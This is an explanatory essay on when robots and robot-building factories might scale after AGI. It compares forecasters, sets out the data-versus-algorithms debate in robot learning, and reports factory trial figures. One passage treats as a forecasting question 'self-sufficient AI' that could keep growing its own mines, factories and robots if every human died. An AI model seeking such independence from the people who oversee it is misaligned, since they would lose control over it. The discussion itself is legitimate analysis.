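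Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo disagree about the reason for the delay. Aschenbrenner expects it to take time to solve a learning problem and test the solution on real machines, while Kokotajlo treats both as nearly finished once superintelligence exists and allots the year to production. Kokotajlo's later work makes superintelligence look less necessary. *AI 2040* is a recommendation rather than a forecast, and in it the United States and China agree to hold AI at the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, GDP in the scenario is growing by about 85 per cent a year by 2032 or 2033. If AI at or below expert level can produce such growth, the robot delay could start at AGI rather than at superintelligence, as Aschenbrenner suggested to Patel.

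Kokotajlo doesn't claim to know what daily life would be like in 2030, but in The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he said he could imagine most people living much as before, near zones full of robot factories.

### Human labour first, then robots, then very small machines

In Kokotajlo's account, people build things under AI direction only at the start of the busy year. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, treats this period as a phase with a large effect of its own.

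They estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold without replacing any manual workers. Coaching could make the average worker about twice as productive, close to the best workers today. Better planning could bring ordinary firms up to the level of top firms, which are about three times as productive as the average. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI could double the manual workforce by moving into manual jobs. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year would need almost nine years for a tenfold rise, so this phase would be important even if it happened only once.

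The estimate could be too low or too high. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Industrial Explosion* passed on David Manheim's objection that the best workers may be many times better than average, which would make the gain bigger. But top firms presumably owe some of their lead to better machines, which an AI system can't supply by giving instructions. Hadshar and Davidson also concede that people's ability to adapt and government rules would determine how quickly the gain arrived.

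In the next phase, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Hadshar and Davidson expect a large set of factories that make parts for one another's machines and can together reproduce the whole set, rather than a single robot that copies itself. To estimate how fast the factories could multiply, they compare what American factories produce in a year with the value of the buildings and equipment they use. The ratio is about a half, so factories that made only more factories would double in roughly two years. Working day and night under better management might cut that to one year. Elsewhere in the note they say "a few years", so the one-year figure is best read as the fast end of their estimate.

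Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar rate from US government tables of what each industry buys from the others. But he expects output to take several years to double at first, because so few robots would exist when AGI arrives.

In the last phase, machines build objects on the smallest scales. The note calls this nanotechnology, and Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill call it "atomically precise manufacturing" in the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* Small things can reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Hadshar and Davidson take days or weeks as the shortest time in which robots could ever double. A reader objected that evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible rate, so engineers might beat it. But fruit flies don't make steel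 or computer chips, so the comparison would hold only once small machines could make everything a modern economy uses.

Hadshar and Davidson agree with Aschenbrenner that AI will speed up before factories do. A trained model can run in millions of copies at once, whereas even a perfected robot would take years to produce in the millions. They disagree with him about the human phase, which he expects to be brief. They don't say how long it would last, but an industry in the middle of a tenfold expansion with human workers would have less reason to end that phase quickly. They give no calendar dates.

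### Automation without an intelligence explosion

Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, whose review of the economic arguments came up earlier, also expect explosive growth, but they don't think a burst of AI research will set it off. Both worked on AI forecasting at the research group Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work.

In a 2025 interview with Patel, who has invested in Mechanize, Besiroglu compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but farming, transport, law and finance changed at the same time, and people moved to the cities. He expects very smart AI to also be one change among many. On this view, robots would improve alongside everything else, rather than after a superintelligence is finished and starts working on them.

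According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, sceptics expect AI to get a little better and automate a little more of the economy, including chip factories. They expect the extra chips to make AI a little better again, and the cycle to continue for decades. Kokotajlo's team replies, as Aschenbrenner does, that smarter researchers would use the existing chips more efficiently, so AI could improve rapidly without waiting for new factories.

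Erdil expects AI to be able to do everything a remote worker does in about 2045, and Besiroglu expects this about five years sooner. They base their estimates on a rough count of past breakthroughs. Over ten years, AI learned to play complex games, then to use language, then perhaps to reason and write code, or about one major ability every three years. The computing power used for training grew by nine or ten OOMs in that time. They think AI still lacks several abilities, such as staying coherent over very long tasks and acting independently, but that training compute can grow by only three or four more OOMs before data centres, power and chip plants take up a sizeable share of world output.

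Aschenbrenner also expects the growth in computing power to run out, so the dispute is about how much AI still lacks. Patel put Aschenbrenner's case to Besiroglu, that current models are already intelligent and mostly need unhobbling. Besiroglu answered that someone could have said the same of AlphaZero, which taught itself Go and chess, but training it on text wouldn't have made it general. Patel pointed out that teaching language models to reason had taken very little extra computing. Besiroglu thought it looked easy only because years of work on data, hardware and efficiency had come first.

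Counting abilities is subjective, since another person could divide the same decade into two breakthroughs or six. Progress on long tasks has also been fast. METR measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete alone, and found that it grew exponentially for years. Kokotajlo believes the growth rate is now rising, but METR's tests have become too easy to show whether he is right.

It isn't clear whether either man still holds his 2025 date. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks published forecasts by both, and names Besiroglu as an exception to the general shortening of timelines between 2023 and 2025. It also reports that everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date, but not whether Besiroglu or Erdil was among them.

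Their dates cover remote work, not robots. Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because the hardest remote work already requires spatial reasoning and real-time control. If he and their dates are right, the robot buildout could begin soon after 2040 or 2045. Two of their former colleagues, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, discussed a faster path on Epoch's podcast, in which the economy would be growing 10 per cent a year by 2035.

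### When AI could do without people

Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated a stricter milestone in Asterisk, which Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. AI systems would reach it when they had their own mines, power plants, factories and robots, and could go on increasing their numbers if every human died. The first robot-built factory could appear long before that, since people could still supply its parts and repair its machines.

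Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Cotra expects developers to automate physical and digital work in parallel while AI becomes more generally intelligent, as they are already trying to do. Her forecast therefore doesn't depend on superintelligence arriving first. She suspects that robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their hardware. She also thinks superintelligent systems might bypass ordinary robots by directing laboratory work until they have tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

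Lee's doubts come from reporting on machines that worked but spread slowly. After visiting a university where Starship's wheeled delivery robots were bringing people lunch, he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but the robots still weren't everywhere, probably because they need maintenance and earn little. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. Aschenbrenner needs far fewer to start the buildout, but Lee's range for this step alone is longer than the whole delay Aschenbrenner expects from robotics.

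#### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thought it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the semiconductor plants if everyone in the industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. His reason was that thousands of workers in Taiwan know things such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing.

Cotra answered that by then companies would have trained AI systems on that knowledge, because replacing such a worker is profitable. She said the systems might also be intelligent enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Clara Collier, who moderated, pointed out that companies have less incentive to automate the many obscure suppliers further up the chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover those jobs, much as training on a broad range of text taught AI systems to converse, code and write essays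 at about the same time.

Lee's thought experiment is a stronger objection to self-sufficient AI than to Aschenbrenner's robot factories, because in Aschenbrenner's account the Taiwanese workers are still alive and AI systems could learn from them on the job. However, the workers would have to be willing to teach their replacements, and an American company would need access to them.

#### Whether automation would pay

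Collier suggested that a chip plant without workers would be hugely profitable. Lee wasn't sure, because the owner would save thousands of salaries but the plant might not run any faster. He guessed that machines already do most of the routine work. Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more plants. AI companies are already straining TSMC's capacity, and she expects demand to grow faster than its production.

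Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but wondered whether the shortage is of manual labor or expertise. If it is expertise, AI that coaches human workers would relieve much of the shortage, and robots would add less. Companies would then have a reason to keep using human workers directed by AI for longer than Aschenbrenner expects.

Lee thinks AI could run a society by directing people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything affordably, though he hopes nobody would accept it. He expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of the work in many jobs and people to do the rest, often in scattered places such as a mine in Chile. Binder estimates that even if people had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short, so the need for people wouldn't prevent a very large buildout.

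Cotra and Lee roughly agree on what evidence would settle their dispute. Lee would change his mind if cheap, reliable humanoids multiplied quickly, even if their hands were poor, because factories could install bigger knobs for them. Cotra wants someone to count the people the world's AI systems depend on and track whether that number falls. She guesses it is tens of millions.

The dates in the table refer to different events, so the gap between Cotra and Aschenbrenner, for example, is smaller than it looks.

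| View | What comes first | What sets the pace | Stated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Automated researchers and superintelligence, then a brief period when AI directs human workers | Robot learning, physical testing and the first production run | None for robots; his other dates imply 2030–2033 |
| Kokotajlo | Superintelligence, which then directs people converting car factories | How fast factories can switch to robots under wartime urgency | 2028 in *AI 2027*; his team's later date for superintelligence implies about 2031 |
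| Forethought | AI-directed human labour, after the intelligence explosion has begun | How fast factories can make more factories, at first about a year or more per doubling | None |
| Besiroglu and Erdil | Gradual automation across many sectors | New AI abilities and the computing power to reach them | All remote work by about 2045 (Erdil) or 2040 (Besiroglu); none for robots |
| Cotra | Physical and digital automation in parallel | How intelligent AI becomes, more than the quality of robot bodies | Self-sufficient AI more likely than not within ten years |
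| Lee | Specialised machines, with people doing what is left | Cost, repairs and the scale of production | Self-sufficient AI in 50 years (median), possibly never |

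## Whether better algorithms or more physical data will make robots work

Cotra suspects that a lack of intelligence limits robots more than their hardware does, which leaves open how they would become more intelligent. Aschenbrenner expects researchers to find better learning algorithms. Many roboticists think robots mostly lack data on handling objects, and that someone will have to collect it in the physical world. Neither side had much evidence when Aschenbrenner was writing in 2024. Since then, several companies have trained large models for robots, and researchers have begun to test whether language models can do robotics research.

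### How companies train a robot model

A robot foundation model is a neural network that developers train on many tasks, and often on many robots, before adapting it to new ones. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence and a professor at UC Berkeley, explained how the company builds its models.

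The engineers begin with a vision-language model, the kind of multimodal model Aschenbrenner recommends starting from. Physical Intelligence built on Gemma, a language model that Google trained and released.

The engineers then attach an "action expert", a part of the network that produces movements. A joint angle can take any value, so the action expert can't pick from a fixed list as a language model does when it picks the next word. It uses a method called flow matching. Suppose A is a list of numbers that describes a short stretch of correct movement, and ε is a list of random numbers of the same length. During training, a computer mixes the two:

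x = t A + (1 − t) ε

Here t can be any number from 0 to 1. The network receives x, t, the camera images and the instruction, and learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the random numbers to the correct movement. When the robot has to act, it starts with random numbers and changes them in small steps, each in the direction the network predicts, until they describe a movement.

The correct movements come mostly from people who operate robots by remote control. Ken Goldberg, a UC Berkeley roboticist and co-founder of the package-sorting robot company Ambi Robotics, compares this work to puppeteering in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). An operator uses the robot to fold a towel repeatedly while a computer records the video and the position of every motor. The network then learns to do what the operator did in the same situation, which is called imitation learning.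 Some developers also let virtual copies of the robot practise in a simulator, where mistakes don't damage anything.

Reinforcement learning on real machines is usually the last stage of training. The robot attempts the task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and further training makes the successful movements more likely. Levine said that a robot with no prior knowledge would take far too long to learn this way, much as a small child takes years to learn basic skills. A robot that can already almost do the job learns quickly from its mistakes. Physical Intelligence released its first general model, π0, in October 2024 and added reinforcement learning in November 2025. By March 2026 the company had a method for improving precise movements with a few hours of data.

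People can also teach a competent robot by talking to it. Levine's team found that someone could improve π0.5, a model from April 2025, by standing beside the robot and giving it instructions, such as to put the cup in the sink.

### Why simulated practice often fails on real objects

Simulation should be the cheapest source of training data for robots. Goldberg says it works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but is notoriously unreliable for those that handle objects.

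Contact is hard to simulate. When a gripper holds a glass, both surfaces deform slightly, and the friction between them depends on tiny irregularities that engineers can hardly measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop the glass. The simulated video looks right, but the physics is slightly wrong, so the robot learns movements that work only in the simulator.

Engineers often deal with this through domain randomisation, which means changing the simulated friction, weights and other properties from one practice run to the next. The robot has to find a way of moving that works across the whole range. This suits walking, because a cautious gait can cope with many kinds of floor. It probably helps less with inserting a tight-fitting part, because there may be no single movement that works at every level of friction.

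Levine objects more generally that a system can use experience it makes up to rehearse and compare options, but can't learn anything new about the world from it. That is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligent researchers to do as much of their work as possible in simulation. They could write a far better simulator than people can, but they would still need measurements of real materials to put into it. But they might need to measure each material only once, and could then run any number of trials. Levine also expects simulation to become more useful once models have learned enough from real data, just as a trainee pilot gets more out of a simulator by knowing what a real aeroplane is for.

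### The 100,000-year data gap

In his best-known argument, Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need video paired with motor commands, and the largest such dataset reported by then held about one year of it, which took a little under a year to collect. At that pace, he writes, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT will arrive in 100,000 years. He repeated the argument in a January 2026 interview, Goldberg and Euchner's *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*.

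Goldberg considers making up the difference with internet video. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, and much of it shows people cooking or folding laundry. But software can't yet recover the exact movements of fingers and objects from two-dimensional video, and he doesn't expect it to in the foreseeable future.

The arithmetic depends heavily on the collection rate not changing. If 100,000 robots worked around the clock, they would record 100,000 years of experience in one year, and China alone installed more than three times that many industrial robots in 2025. But most of those robots repeat one motion all day, and Goldberg says their owners save little of the data. Useful training data has to vary, so the robots would need to do many different jobs, which today's robots can't do.

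People could supply the data instead. Generalist, a company that trains robot models, reported in April 2026 that it had more than 500,000 hours (about 57 years) of recordings from cheap devices that people wear while they work. Reaching 100,000 years that way would take about 440,000 people wearing the devices full-time for a year. At $20 an hour, their wages would total about $17.5 billion, less than a fifth of the cost of the $100 billion cluster that Aschenbrenner thinks plausible. If robots can learn from recordings of human hands, a few companies could afford to close the data gap.

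Robots may not need 100,000 years of data. Goldberg took that figure from Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, but Levine, at the same company, estimated a much smaller gap. He pointed out that robot recordings take up a lot of storage but contain little information for their size, because each moment looks much like the one before. He put the gap between his company's data and the datasets used for models that handle both images and text at ten to a hundred times. He said nobody knows how much data is enough.

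Goldberg and Levine both expect general-purpose robots eventually and think that robots will collect most of their data while doing useful work. They disagree about how to build the first useful robots. Levine wants a foundation model that is good enough to start on a limited range of jobs. Goldberg would combine machine learning with older engineering methods, such as calculating the joint angles that bring a gripper to a given point. His company's machines have sorted more than 100 million packages this way and collected 22 years of data in four years.

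Each man's company is betting on the approach he recommends. The dispute goes well beyond the two of them. The Robot Report describes a companion article to Goldberg's in which roboticists from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich summarise it. Goldberg's approach might also suit Aschenbrenner's automated researchers better than he realises, because it consists of mathematics and code, and engineers can test each part separately.

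### Touch

The number of hours of data doesn't matter if the recordings leave out something essential, and Rodney Brooks argues in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that they leave out touch. Brooks led a robotics group at MIT, and his companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains that investors ask why he bothers when humanoids are about to take over.

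Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, after researchers have numbed her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly, drops matches, and takes four times as long, although she can see her hand and still feel the rest of it. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks says that no laboratory has built anything close to this.

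Defenders of learning from data usually reply that it has already beaten hand-designed methods at recognising speech, labelling images and producing text. Brooks answers that engineers prepared the data carefully in all these cases. Speech systems, for example, clean up and divide the sound with techniques telephone engineers developed by working out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has done similar work for touch, and there is no standard way to record it and play it back. He thinks companies that train humanoids on video of human hands, as Tesla and Figure said they were doing, are collecting the wrong data.

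He also suspects robots are learning the wrong thing. Most methods train a robot to choose its next action from what its sensors currently show. He thinks people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go, a skill a robot would have to learn separately. He concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away, after 2035.

Part of this argument has already weakened. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who judged from videos that robots trained on demonstrations were accurate to about one to three centimetres, enough to fold towels. Generalist's robots have since packed phones into cases and sorted car parts into kits. The company agrees with him that remote control produces slow, clumsy data because operators can't feel what the robot feels. People wearing recording devices can feel what they are holding, so their movements reflect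 their sense of touch even when the devices don't record it.

Holson also proposed a humanoid "Olympics" of 15 tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence announced in a post, *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, that it had solved a series of very difficult manipulation tasks, apparently from this challenge. But it had trained its model further on those tasks, whereas Brooks wants hands that can handle unforeseen tasks.

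Robot factories may not need hands that good. Brooks's objection applies to machines meant to do any human job, including the humanoids that Aschenbrenner imagines walking into existing factories. A factory designed for robots could use parts that are easy to grip. Brooks notes that shippers similarly use more and more soft packaging that suction cups can pick up. Touch would therefore be a bigger obstacle at the start of the buildout, when robots had to work with parts and buildings designed for people.

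### Results since 2024

After showing that a robot can learn a chore, Physical Intelligence said that its π0.5 model could clean up a kitchen or bedroom the robot had never been in. A year later, the company's *π0.7* (2026) reported "the first signs of compositional generalization", meaning that the robot combined skills from different tasks to do something new. One type of robot folded laundry even though the training data contained no examples of that type doing so.

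Levine had described smaller cases. A laundry robot accidentally picked up two T-shirts, folded one and threw the other back in the bin, though nobody had deliberately trained it to do that. When Patel turned a pair of shorts inside out as a test, the robot turned them the right way before folding them. These anecdotes are encouraging, but they don't show how often a robot fails.

Generalist first trains its models on the wearable recordings, which include no robots, and then on about an hour of robot data for each task. For three tasks, it compared its April 2026 model, GEN-1, with its November 2025 model, GEN-0, and with a version of GEN-0 without the initial training.

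| Task | GEN-0 without the initial training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The two GEN-0 columns are good evidence that data matters, because the same kind of model did much better after learning from recordings of people. An earlier report, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, found that success kept rising as the company added more of this data. Different people collected the initial data and the task data, and they did so in different places, so the model couldn't have succeeded just by remembering a room.

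The rise from 64 to 99 per cent is harder to interpret. GEN-1 had more data and computing power than GEN-0, but Generalist also changed the training methods, added reinforcement learning and improved how the model runs. The company doesn't separate these effects, so the result doesn't show whether algorithms or data matter more.

Generalist's GEN-1 model folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models, and packed 1,800 blocks in a row without help. At 12 seconds a box, a 99 per cent success rate would still mean about three failures an hour. Generalist admits that GEN-1 doesn't reach 99 per cent on some of the tasks the company tried, and that some jobs need a higher rate.

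Generalist and Physical Intelligence chose the tasks, ran the tests and sell the models. A test by the AI company Anthropic gives some idea of what an outsider might find. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports that MolmoAct, a robot model Anthropic didn't make, competently handled the 40 standard tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, but couldn't complete any of three new tasks the researchers made from LIBERO scenes. Three tasks are very few, and it is unclear whether the researchers picked them because MolmoAct failed. But robot models have often looked better on familiar tests than on new ones, so the newer companies' claims of generalisation need this kind of check.

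Levine's forecast assumes that these gaps will close soon. In September 2025 he hoped that within one or two years a robot would be doing something that people wanted done. He was reluctant to say when a robot could run a whole house without help, but when Patel pressed him to name a date, he agreed that five years was a good median, which means 2030. He declined to estimate how much of the world's physical work robots would be doing by then, and he expected people and robots to work together at first.

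The near-term part of the forecast looks reasonable so far. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a trial service that lets customers adapt its models to their own robots, although that doesn't show how well those robots work. The 2030 date matters more for Aschenbrenner. Levine doesn't assume help from superintelligence, so if he is right, people will have solved much of robot learning by about the time Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to arrive.

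### Language models as robotics researchers

Aschenbrenner's distinctive claim is that automated AI researchers would find the methods human roboticists hadn't found. An early version of the idea was already working when he wrote. In 2023, a system called Eureka used a language model to write reward functions, the programs that score a robot's behaviour during reinforcement learning. A reward function might add points for moving forward and subtract them for wobbling. The model writes 16 candidates, Eureka trains a controller in simulation with each one, and the model uses the training statistics to write a better batch. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, Eureka's reward functions beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks.

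*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that a real four-legged robot trained with a reward Eureka found in simulation alone didn't walk, with a measured forward speed of 0.0 metres per second. A successor, DrEureka, also let the language model choose how much to vary friction and other conditions in the simulator, and its robots walked. This supports Aschenbrenner, because the language model fixed the problem with a better method and no large physical dataset. But the task was walking, for which simulators already work well.

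*Project Fetch* (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models help people who know little about robots. Eight Anthropic employees formed two teams, one with access to Claude, and tried to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long, mostly because Claude helped it connect to the robot's sensors. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball autonomously. The experiment had only two teams and lasted one day, so it shows little about the size of the effect.

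Ten months later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, the same robot dog and had a researcher do little more than plug in the laptop and approve commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, Opus 4.7 took under ten minutes, compared with about three hours for the team with Claude and six for the team without it. It could get the dog behind the ball but controlled the push badly, so it still couldn't program the dog to bring the ball back. A researcher with more robotics experience did write a program that worked. Ilie and colleagues add that none of the tasks required Claude to create the low-level control that moves the robot's legs.

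Berman and colleagues tested that kind of control a month later with several companies' models. The models succeeded between 0 and 5.5 per cent of the time when guiding a robot arm step by step through the LIBERO tasks, and none got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. They did better when they had four hours, a graphics chip and control of the reward to train a controller for a robot dog, and newer models mostly did better than older ones.

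Small changes to the tools had large effects in these tests. Giving Claude Mythos Preview a cursor that reported what it was pointing at, and how far away that was, raised its success with the arm from 6 to 32 per cent on a set of ten tasks. This suggests the model couldn't judge positions well from images, a weakness developers might fix fairly soon. Outside the simulator, no model could guide a robot dog around one loop of an office corridor. Grok 4.1 Fast mistook a table's reflection in a glass door for the table and sent the dog towards the door.

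Automated researchers would mostly improve robots, which is a different skill from operating them. *ENPIRE* (2026) comes closest to testing that skill. Its developers built a set of robot stations, each with its own coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs. After every attempt, the system resets the scene and checks the result, and the agent revises the robot's software and tries again. The agents could choose their own methods, including imitation and reinforcement learning. They reached 99 per cent success at pushing a block into position, putting pins in a box and cutting a zip tie with a cutter.

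This is evidence that AI can do some of the research Aschenbrenner has in mind, on physical machines and with little human effort. But the agents were tuning robots for particular tasks. Aschenbrenner needs them to discover a method that lets a robot learn many tasks quickly, and nobody has shown yet that they can.

*SEAR* (2026), an October study of seven language models, lists seven agents for improving robots released since mid-September. In one of its set-ups, an agent writes programs that perform a task, records robots running them, and uses the best recordings to train Physical Intelligence's π0.5. The agent therefore supplies data as well as algorithms, which makes the choice between them less clear-cut. The study covers 330 simulated tasks and only five physical ones, so even AI agents doing the research get far more practice in simulation. Goldberg appears to see some promise in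 such agents, since *RACaP* (2026) lists him as a co-author of a 2026 paper on a "multiagent self-learning harness" for automation.

Physical trials will matter more as robots improve, because rarer failures take longer to measure. By the usual statistical standards, a laboratory needs about 2,300 trials of each method to show that one succeeds 99 per cent of the time and another 98 per cent. It needs about 23,500 of each to distinguish 99.9 per cent from 99.8. At one attempt a minute, a single robot would take 33 days to make the second comparison, while 10,000 robots could make about 300 of them a day.

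So physical testing needn't take decades, even for very reliable robots. But Aschenbrenner's hundred million researchers would have to share a few hundred careful experiments a day. They would need to choose those experiments extremely well, or find a way to predict real failures from simulated ones.

### What would settle the disagreement

The cleanest way to compare the effects of algorithms and data would be to vary one while holding the other fixed. For example, a company could train an old method and a new one on the same recordings. The results would favour Aschenbrenner if the new method did far better on tasks that the recordings didn't include, and Goldberg if new methods made little difference and success kept rising with more hours of recordings. A company like Generalist could run this experiment now.

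Testing Brooks's claim requires a similar comparison, between a robot that learns only from video and movement and one that also learns from touch. The tasks should be ones where the hand blocks the view of what it is doing, such as lighting a match or threading a nut onto a bolt. If the robot without touch data did as well as the other, Brooks would be wrong about what the recordings lack.

The most informative test of automated researchers would give AI agents and experienced roboticists the same robots and the same number of physical trials, then compare their methods on robots and tasks new to both groups. Aschenbrenner's forecast would look much stronger if the agents' method needed a tenth as many trials as the roboticists' method to learn a new job. If the agents did better only in simulation, or only on tasks they had practised, the delay before an industrial explosion would depend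 on how fast people could build robots and collect data.

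## From a working robot to factories that build robots

Even if researchers made robots that could learn a new factory job quickly, the other two delays Aschenbrenner concedes, physical testing and the first production run, would remain. Since he wrote the essay in 2024, companies have shipped tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and a few have published figures from factory trials.

### Reliability over a hundred steps

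A demonstration shows that a robot can do a job once, but a factory needs the same job done correctly thousands of times. Suppose a job has n steps, the robot gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake doesn't make another more likely. The chance of finishing without a mistake is:

P = pⁿ

A robot that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 100-step job without error about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. Longer jobs need much higher reliability at each step. 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, reports from Tesla's October earnings call that Optimus, the company's humanoid, has about 10,000 parts. If each part took one step to fit, a robot that got 99.99 per cent of steps right would still make at least one mistake in 63 per cent of the Optimus robots it assembled.

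The formula underestimates the success rate of a robot that notices and corrects its mistakes, as human assemblers do. If the robot catches and corrects nine errors in ten, its effective reliability at each step rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, and it completes the 100-step job 90 per cent of the time. But a robot can't undo a stripped thread, and it may not notice a slightly damaged bearing that fails months later.

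Nobody knows how long it takes to get from one level of reliability to the next. Lee told Asterisk that ten years ago Waymo's software handled about 99 per cent of cases correctly, and that predicting when it would reach 99.99 turned out to be very hard. A factory should be easier to handle than a city street, because engineers control the surroundings and most mistakes only ruin a part.

### Breakdowns, repairs and hands

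Robots also break down. The share of time a robot is available for work is:

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + time to repair)

A robot that fails every 50 hours and takes an hour to fix is available 98 per cent of the time. That is fine for one machine, but a line stops when any of its stations stops. One line at ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, has 26 to 28 workstations, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. If 27 robots in a row were each available 98 per cent of the time, all would be working at once only 58 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent each, the figure would be 97 per cent. Factories reduce the problem by storing extra parts between stations or keeping a replacement robot ready.

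The repairs themselves needn't hold up an industrial explosion, as long as robots can do them. In the example, they would take about one robot-hour in 50. If the repairs require a skilled person, a million robots would need about 20,000 technicians on duty at any moment.

Physical testing is slow mainly because parts wear out. Engineers can measure random breakdowns quickly by running many robots at once. If 3,000 robots each run for an hour without failing, engineers can conclude with the usual statistical confidence that failures average at least 1,000 hours apart. But that assumes a robot is no more likely to fail in its thousandth hour than in its first, and gears, cables and finger joints get worse with use. A robot working 20 hours a day takes about eight months to reach 5,000 hours. Engineers can shorten the test by running a hand faster or under heavier loads, and superintelligent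 AI engineers would presumably predict wear better than people do. Even so, two or three rounds of testing and redesign could easily take a year.

Hands and arms will probably need the most rounds of redesign. Figure reports in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* that the forearm was the part of its Figure 02 humanoid that failed most often at a BMW plant in South Carolina. The forearm's motors and wiring have to fit into a small space without overheating. Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for the next model. Tesla's managers call the hand the hardest piece of Optimus's hardware because it needs custom gears that last.

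### What the factory trials measured

At BMW, Figure 02 robots put sheet-metal parts on a fixture for welding. ZhaoFeng uses about a dozen Kuavo humanoids from Leju Robotics to load bearing parts. The phone and car maker Xiaomi has tried its own humanoids in its car factory, according to Estado de Minas' *Xiaomi anuncia jornada de oito horas de robô humanoide em fábrica* (2026). In Spain, the car-parts supplier Novares taught a Unitree humanoid a task with 12 demonstrations in 11 minutes, according to Innovation Post's *Novares testa l'umanoide Unitree in fabbrica*.

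| Trial | Pace | Success rate | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 at BMW, 2025 | about 72 parts an hour | target above 99%, no result given | over 1,250 hours |
| Kuavo at ZhaoFeng | 35–40 seconds a part, against about 15 for a skilled worker | over 98% | about 1,000 hours |
| Xiaomi, fastening nuts, March 2026 | 76 seconds a cycle | 90.2% | 3 hours |
| Xiaomi, sorting console covers, November 2026 | no figure | no figure | 8 hours |
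| Unitree robot at Novares | 200 cycles in an hour | no figure | 1 hour |

All of these numbers come from companies with a reason to look good, so what they leave out matters. Figure required its robots at BMW to handle three parts every 84 seconds, with more than 99 per cent of cycles correct in each shift and no human interventions, but it doesn't say how often they met those requirements. Three parts every 84 seconds is about 129 an hour. The published totals give an average of 72, a little over half the required pace, though the robots may have spent some of those hours on tests or waiting for the line.

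BMW also adapted the plant to the robots, adding extra safety barriers and partitions and improving its 5G coverage, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that the robots did one job for the whole trial while the people around them switched between jobs and dealt with anything unexpected. BMW plans to give the next model, Figure 03, a more varied task. It will take unsorted parts out of containers and arrange them in the order the assembly line needs, Torka writes in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*.

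The ZhaoFeng trial is more informative because it includes a human comparison. A worker who takes 15 seconds a part would load the robots' 60,000 parts in 250 hours, so in a year a dozen robots did about six weeks of one person's work. Much of that year probably went on getting the robots to work, since they couldn't grip the parts steadily at first and needed about 15,000 practice grasps. But the trial still shows why the number of robots is a poor measure of the labour they do. AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker, has proposed a better measure, which multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work unaided and by their output relative to a benchmark, according to PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*. With a skilled worker as the benchmark, the ZhaoFeng robots score 250.

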